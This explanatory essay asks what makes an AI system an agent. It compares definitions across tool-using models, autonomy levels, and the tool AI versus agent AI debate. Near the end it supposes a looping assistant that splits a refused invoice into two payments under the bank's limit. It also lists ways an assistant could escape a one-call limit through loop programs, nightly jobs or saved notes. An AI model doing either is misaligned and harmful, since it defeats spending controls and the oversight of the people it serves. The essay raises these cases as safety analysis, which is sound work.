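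The boundary drawn around a person holding a stick could include the stick or leave it out. A wall that falls when a wrecking ball hits it has done something, but most people would attribute the action to the ball and its operator. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have the goal of keeping it at 20 degrees. Behaviour alone can't rule out such goals, because a reward of zero for every outcome is consistent with anything a system does. A fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs seems adaptive if a change in output is enough, but not if the rule itself has to change.

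Abel and colleagues offer a philosophical argument, not a formal proof, and leave open how to choose a frame. Some frames still suit a given purpose better than others. For example, someone who wants to know what an assistant will do after a bank rejects a payment has to draw the boundary around the model and its harness, because the answer depends on both.

Researchers are still proposing new accounts of agency. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) sets out a vocabulary for agency that someone delegates to a system, alongside older frameworks such as reinforcement learning and active inference.

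### The definitions applied

The table applies these definitions to Toolformer, Gorilla, ToolLLaMA with its DFSDT search, and GPT-5.6 Sol in the Codex harness, a current coding agent. Each column covers the model and the software that ran it in the study or product. Gorilla's column covers little more than the model, since the main tests didn't run its calls.

| Definition | Toolformer | Gorilla | ToolLLaMA with DFSDT | Codex |
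|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russell and Norvig: perceives and acts | Yes, loosely: it reads text and queries tools | Only if writing code counts as acting | Yes: it calls live services and reads their replies | Yes: it reads and changes files |
| Wooldridge and Jennings: autonomy, social ability, reactivity, initiative | Mostly no: it calls tools unasked but can't pursue a goal | No: it gives one reply to one request | Partly: it responds to results, but a program directs its search | Mostly: it works alone and revises its approach, within a task someone set |
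| Franklin and Graesser: acts over time and affects what it senses later | Barely: one result changes what it reads, then it can't call again | No: its output never returns to it | Yes, for the length of a request | Yes, while it runs: its edits change the files it reads later |
| Willison: tools in a loop towards a goal | No loop | No loop | Yes | Yes |
| Kenton and colleagues: would adapt if actions had other effects | Only with its training process, which kept calls that helped | Only with the people who prepared its data | Depends on whether a new call after a bad result is a new policy | Same question, but it can also learn of a change from instructions |
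| Abel and colleagues: depends on the frame | Is the rule that opens calls part of it? | Is the programmer who runs the code part of it? | Is the search program part of it? | Are the harness and the user who approves commands part of it? |

Gorilla comes close to being an agent only under the broadest definition, while Codex fairly easily satisfies most definitions. Kenton and colleagues' test unexpectedly separates Toolformer from Gorilla. If the calculator had returned different results, Toolformer's filter would have kept different calls, and the model would have learned to use the calculator differently. Gorilla learned from reference answers that nobody had run, so if an API had stopped working as documented, Gorilla's training would not have changed until someone corrected the data.

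### Two borderline systems

Toolformer takes more initiative than Gorilla. It can call a calculator in the middle of a sentence when the user hasn't asked for one and often doesn't know that one is available. But it can't follow up on the result. If a Wikipedia search returns a page about an unrelated pop single, the model has to finish its sentence with that page in the context.

Toolformer would probably not have been an agent even if the harness had allowed more than one call, because its training data contained no chains of calls. It also called tools much less often without the researchers' special rule for opening calls, so a good part of its tool use originated in that rule rather than in the model.

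A thermostat fits Franklin and Graesser's definition of an agent better than Toolformer does, because it repeatedly senses the effects of its actions and Toolformer does so once. Toolformer can do far more, which is a reason to distinguish agency from ability.

ToolLLaMA with DFSDT can follow up on its tool calls, which Toolformer cannot, but an outside program manages this process. When the model abandons one train station and the program sends it back to choose another, it is hard to say whether the model or the program changed the plan.

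Franklin and Graesser discuss systems made of several agents. Sumpy, a program that maintains a computer's files, has one part that wanders through the folders, another that compresses files and another that backs them up. Each part senses and acts for itself, so each is an agent. In ToolLLM, the model and the program that runs its calls pass Franklin and Graesser's test only together. The model would never return to an earlier point without the program, which would have no calls to run unless the model wrote them.

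*Discovering Agents* gives an example of dividing such a pair badly. In actor-critic reinforcement learning, the critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and the actor takes the action with the best prediction. The critic's only objective is accurate prediction, so an analyst who treats it as the only agent will wrongly conclude that nothing in the system is trying to influence the reward, when the system as a whole plainly is. The analyst can avoid this mistake by modelling the actor and critic as two agents or the whole system as one.

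A language model and its harness can together try to book a flight, even if neither seems to be trying on its own. The model only writes text and the harness only runs what it receives, but if the first airport is too expensive, the two together will try another.

### The case for the whole system

Many people who build these systems think the agent is the model and its harness together. Van Duijn and colleagues' textbook defines it this way, and *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, defines AI agents as compound software systems that include one or more models.

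A model that can write tool calls can be run in a harness that executes one call and shows the user the result. In this arrangement, the system finds a flight from Heathrow and stops. When the same weights run in a loop of about ten lines of code, the system tries another airport, corrects a mistake it made in the calendar and reports back. If the first system isn't an agent and the second is, then being an agent can't be a property of the weights alone.

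The model also lacks things that most definitions of an agent require. It does nothing between runs, and it keeps no record of what it did unless the harness saves one. It depends on the harness for information about what a call did. Franklin and Graesser's remark that an agent's subroutines need not be agents themselves applies here.

One objection is that the argument would also imply that a general who writes orders does not attack. The general moves no troops personally, and the orders would have no effect without messengers. People still say that the general attacked, because the general made the decision. On this view, the harness is a messenger, and a generic one, since the same ten lines of code could serve a travel assistant or a coding agent.

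The comparison to a general is imperfect because a general whose messengers fail to return keeps thinking and may send others, whereas a language model stops entirely when its harness stops calling it. The harness therefore both delivers messages and determines whether the model makes another decision.

### The case for the model

The other side argues that the model is an agent because it makes the decisions. The harness supplies a step limit, a list of tools and a record of what has happened. The model chooses the tool, writes the arguments, interprets the result, and decides whether to try again and when to stop. Training a model on trajectories, or rewarding it for finished tasks, puts these habits into its weights, so it keeps them when someone moves it to a different harness.

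The scores are good evidence for this. With the same search program, ToolLLaMA passed about two-thirds of its requests, while Vicuna and Alpaca passed none. A loop around a model that can't make a useful chain of calls is an agent by Willison's definition, but it gets nothing done. Changing the harness can matter much less. Claude Fable 5, for example, scored nearly the same on Terminal-Bench 2.1 in two harnesses.

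The DFSDT search more than doubled ToolLLaMA's original pass rate, although later tests found smaller gains. A harness probably matters most when it makes up for something the model hasn't learned to do. As training teaches models to correct their own errors, the harness has less to do. In TreeFlex, the trained model chose which earlier point to return to, a decision that ToolLLM had left to a fixed rule. An observer who saw only the calls might not notice whether the model or a fixed rule controlled the search.

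The case for calling the model an agent is weakest on planning. Training has clearly improved how models recover from errors, but there is less evidence that it improves long plans, and a model can choose a sensible next step many times in a row without having planned the sequence. This is a limited objection, because few of the definitions require a plan, and some count even a thermostat as an agent.

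Separating an ability from its use resolves much of the dispute. The trained weights hold most of the ability to choose steps towards a goal, but only a running system uses it. The system is therefore the agent in the sense that it is what acted. But a developer releasing the weights has to worry about the agency in the model, because anyone who downloads them can write the ten lines of code needed to run it as a system.

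### Levels of autonomy

If being an agent depends on several things that vary separately, a yes or no may be the wrong kind of answer. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* distinguishes agency, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, from autonomy, the extent to which developers have designed the system to work without its user. Agency grows with the tools available. A system that can only call a calculator has little agency, but a lot of autonomy if it runs all day with nobody watching. A system with many tools that keeps asking for feedback has more agency and less autonomy.

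The essay then defines five levels of autonomy by what is left for the user to do. The flight request could go as follows at each level:

| Level | User's role | The flight to Lisbon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans the search and asks the assistant to look up Heathrow |
| 2 | Collaborator | The user checks one airport while the assistant checks others, and can take over at any time |
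| 3 | Consultant | The assistant plans and searches, and asks whether a 07:15 departure is too early |
| 4 | Approver | The assistant picks a flight and asks only for a password or permission to pay |
| 5 | Observer | The assistant picks, pays and records the flight; the user can read the log or switch it off |

The model and tools can be the same in every row, so the essay treats autonomy as a decision developers make, not an automatic result of more capable models. A strong model can work at level 1, and a weak one at level 5 if the task is simple enough.

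Among the systems of 2023, ToolLLaMA falls near the top of the scale because it needs no help from the user once it has a request. Gorilla falls near the bottom because it leaves a programmer to run its code. Toolformer resembles the calculator example, since it makes its single call without asking anyone. The levels describe who is involved but not how much a system can accomplish, so a regulator who used only this scale would rank ToolLLaMA above a much more capable coding agent that asks before each command.

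The essay also proposes a way to measure autonomy that fits poorly with its definition. An evaluator runs the agent on a set of tasks without help. If it reaches a chosen success rate, it counts as level 5. If it doesn't, the evaluator lets a user approve actions, then give advice, and so on, until the agent succeeds. But an agent that needs advice because it is bad at the task would receive a low level even if its developers had designed it to run alone. The test measures how much help a system needs, which depends partly on its ability and may differ from how much help it will ask for.

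Levels can suggest more precision than they have. The essay itself describes a level 4 agent that can earn money once a user clicks to approve and a level 5 agent that can do so without the click, but their risks are similar. If users approve everything they see, the two levels differ little in practice.

Some decisions still require a yes or no. A company that bans agents from its payment system has to define what it is banning, and "anything above level 3" would be a clearer rule than "anything with agency". But it may be simpler to ban any software that can send a payment without a person's approval, whether or not anyone calls it an agent.

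### Tool AI and the missing loop

The distinction between tools and agents became a safety question well before models could call functions. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that people worried about advanced AI had paid too little attention to "tool AI", where "tool" means the AI itself, not a program it calls. His example was Google Maps, which works out the best route and displays it but doesn't drive the car. A tool AI would calculate which action best serves some purpose and explain its answer, while an agent would carry the action out. If people could get most of the benefits of AI from tools, they might avoid many of the dangers of agents.

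By this standard, the important distinction is between showing an action and executing it, and a system can execute an action without running in a loop. Gorilla is close to a tool AI because it writes a line of code and a programmer decides whether to run it. A customer-service model limited to one call is not close to a tool AI if that call issues a refund and the harness runs it automatically.

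The writer Gwern Branwen replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that the people who build and buy tool AIs would constantly push to make them agents. A system that waits for a person to approve and carry out every step, he argued, is slower and more expensive than one that acts on its own. He also argued that a system that can choose its own data, calculations and outside resources should learn and reason better than one that has to work with what it receives. Agents would then be better even at the purely informational jobs meant for tools.

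Results with tool-using models support the second part. Even when the task was only to answer questions, the model that Jin and colleagues trained to run its own searches did better than one that received retrieved passages once. Kulveit and colleagues made a similar economic prediction in 2023. They expected developers to connect models' actions more closely to their effects, because a model that adapts quickly and works independently is worth more.

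The pressure to use agents varies with the task. In Kumar and colleagues' comparison, hand-built workflows scored higher than a loop and cost less than half as much. Gwern's argument is strongest for work that nobody can plan in advance, where it is also hardest for a person to check each step.

Limiting a model to a single call instead of running it in a loop does prevent some kinds of harm. Suppose an assistant tries to pay an invoice and the bank refuses because the amount exceeds the daily limit. With a single call, the process stops and a person sees the refusal. In a loop, the model might split the invoice into two payments that each fall below the limit. Neither payment looks alarming on its own, and a developer who had tested only single calls would not have seen this behavior. This ability to find a way around an obstacle is close to what Kenton and colleagues test for, and it is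 a large part of why they want to identify agents.

A single tool call is equally dangerous whether or not the model runs in a loop. One call can send a payment to the wrong account, delete a customer's records or email a private document to a stranger.

A limit of one call is also easy to get around. If the tool runs code, the model can write a program that contains a loop, or one that the computer will run every night. If the assistant can save notes that the harness adds to later requests, those notes affect what it later reads, and over a period of days it begins to meet Franklin and Graesser's definition. A user who pastes each result back into the chat and follows each new suggestion is also running a loop, by hand. That user can stop at any step, which is a safeguard as long as they keep reading the results and suggestions.

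The harm a single action can do depends more on what the calls are allowed to change than on how many there are. An agent that can search a company's records all day but cannot alter them or send anything out may waste money and reach the wrong conclusions. A model with one call and permission to delete the records can do more damage in a second.
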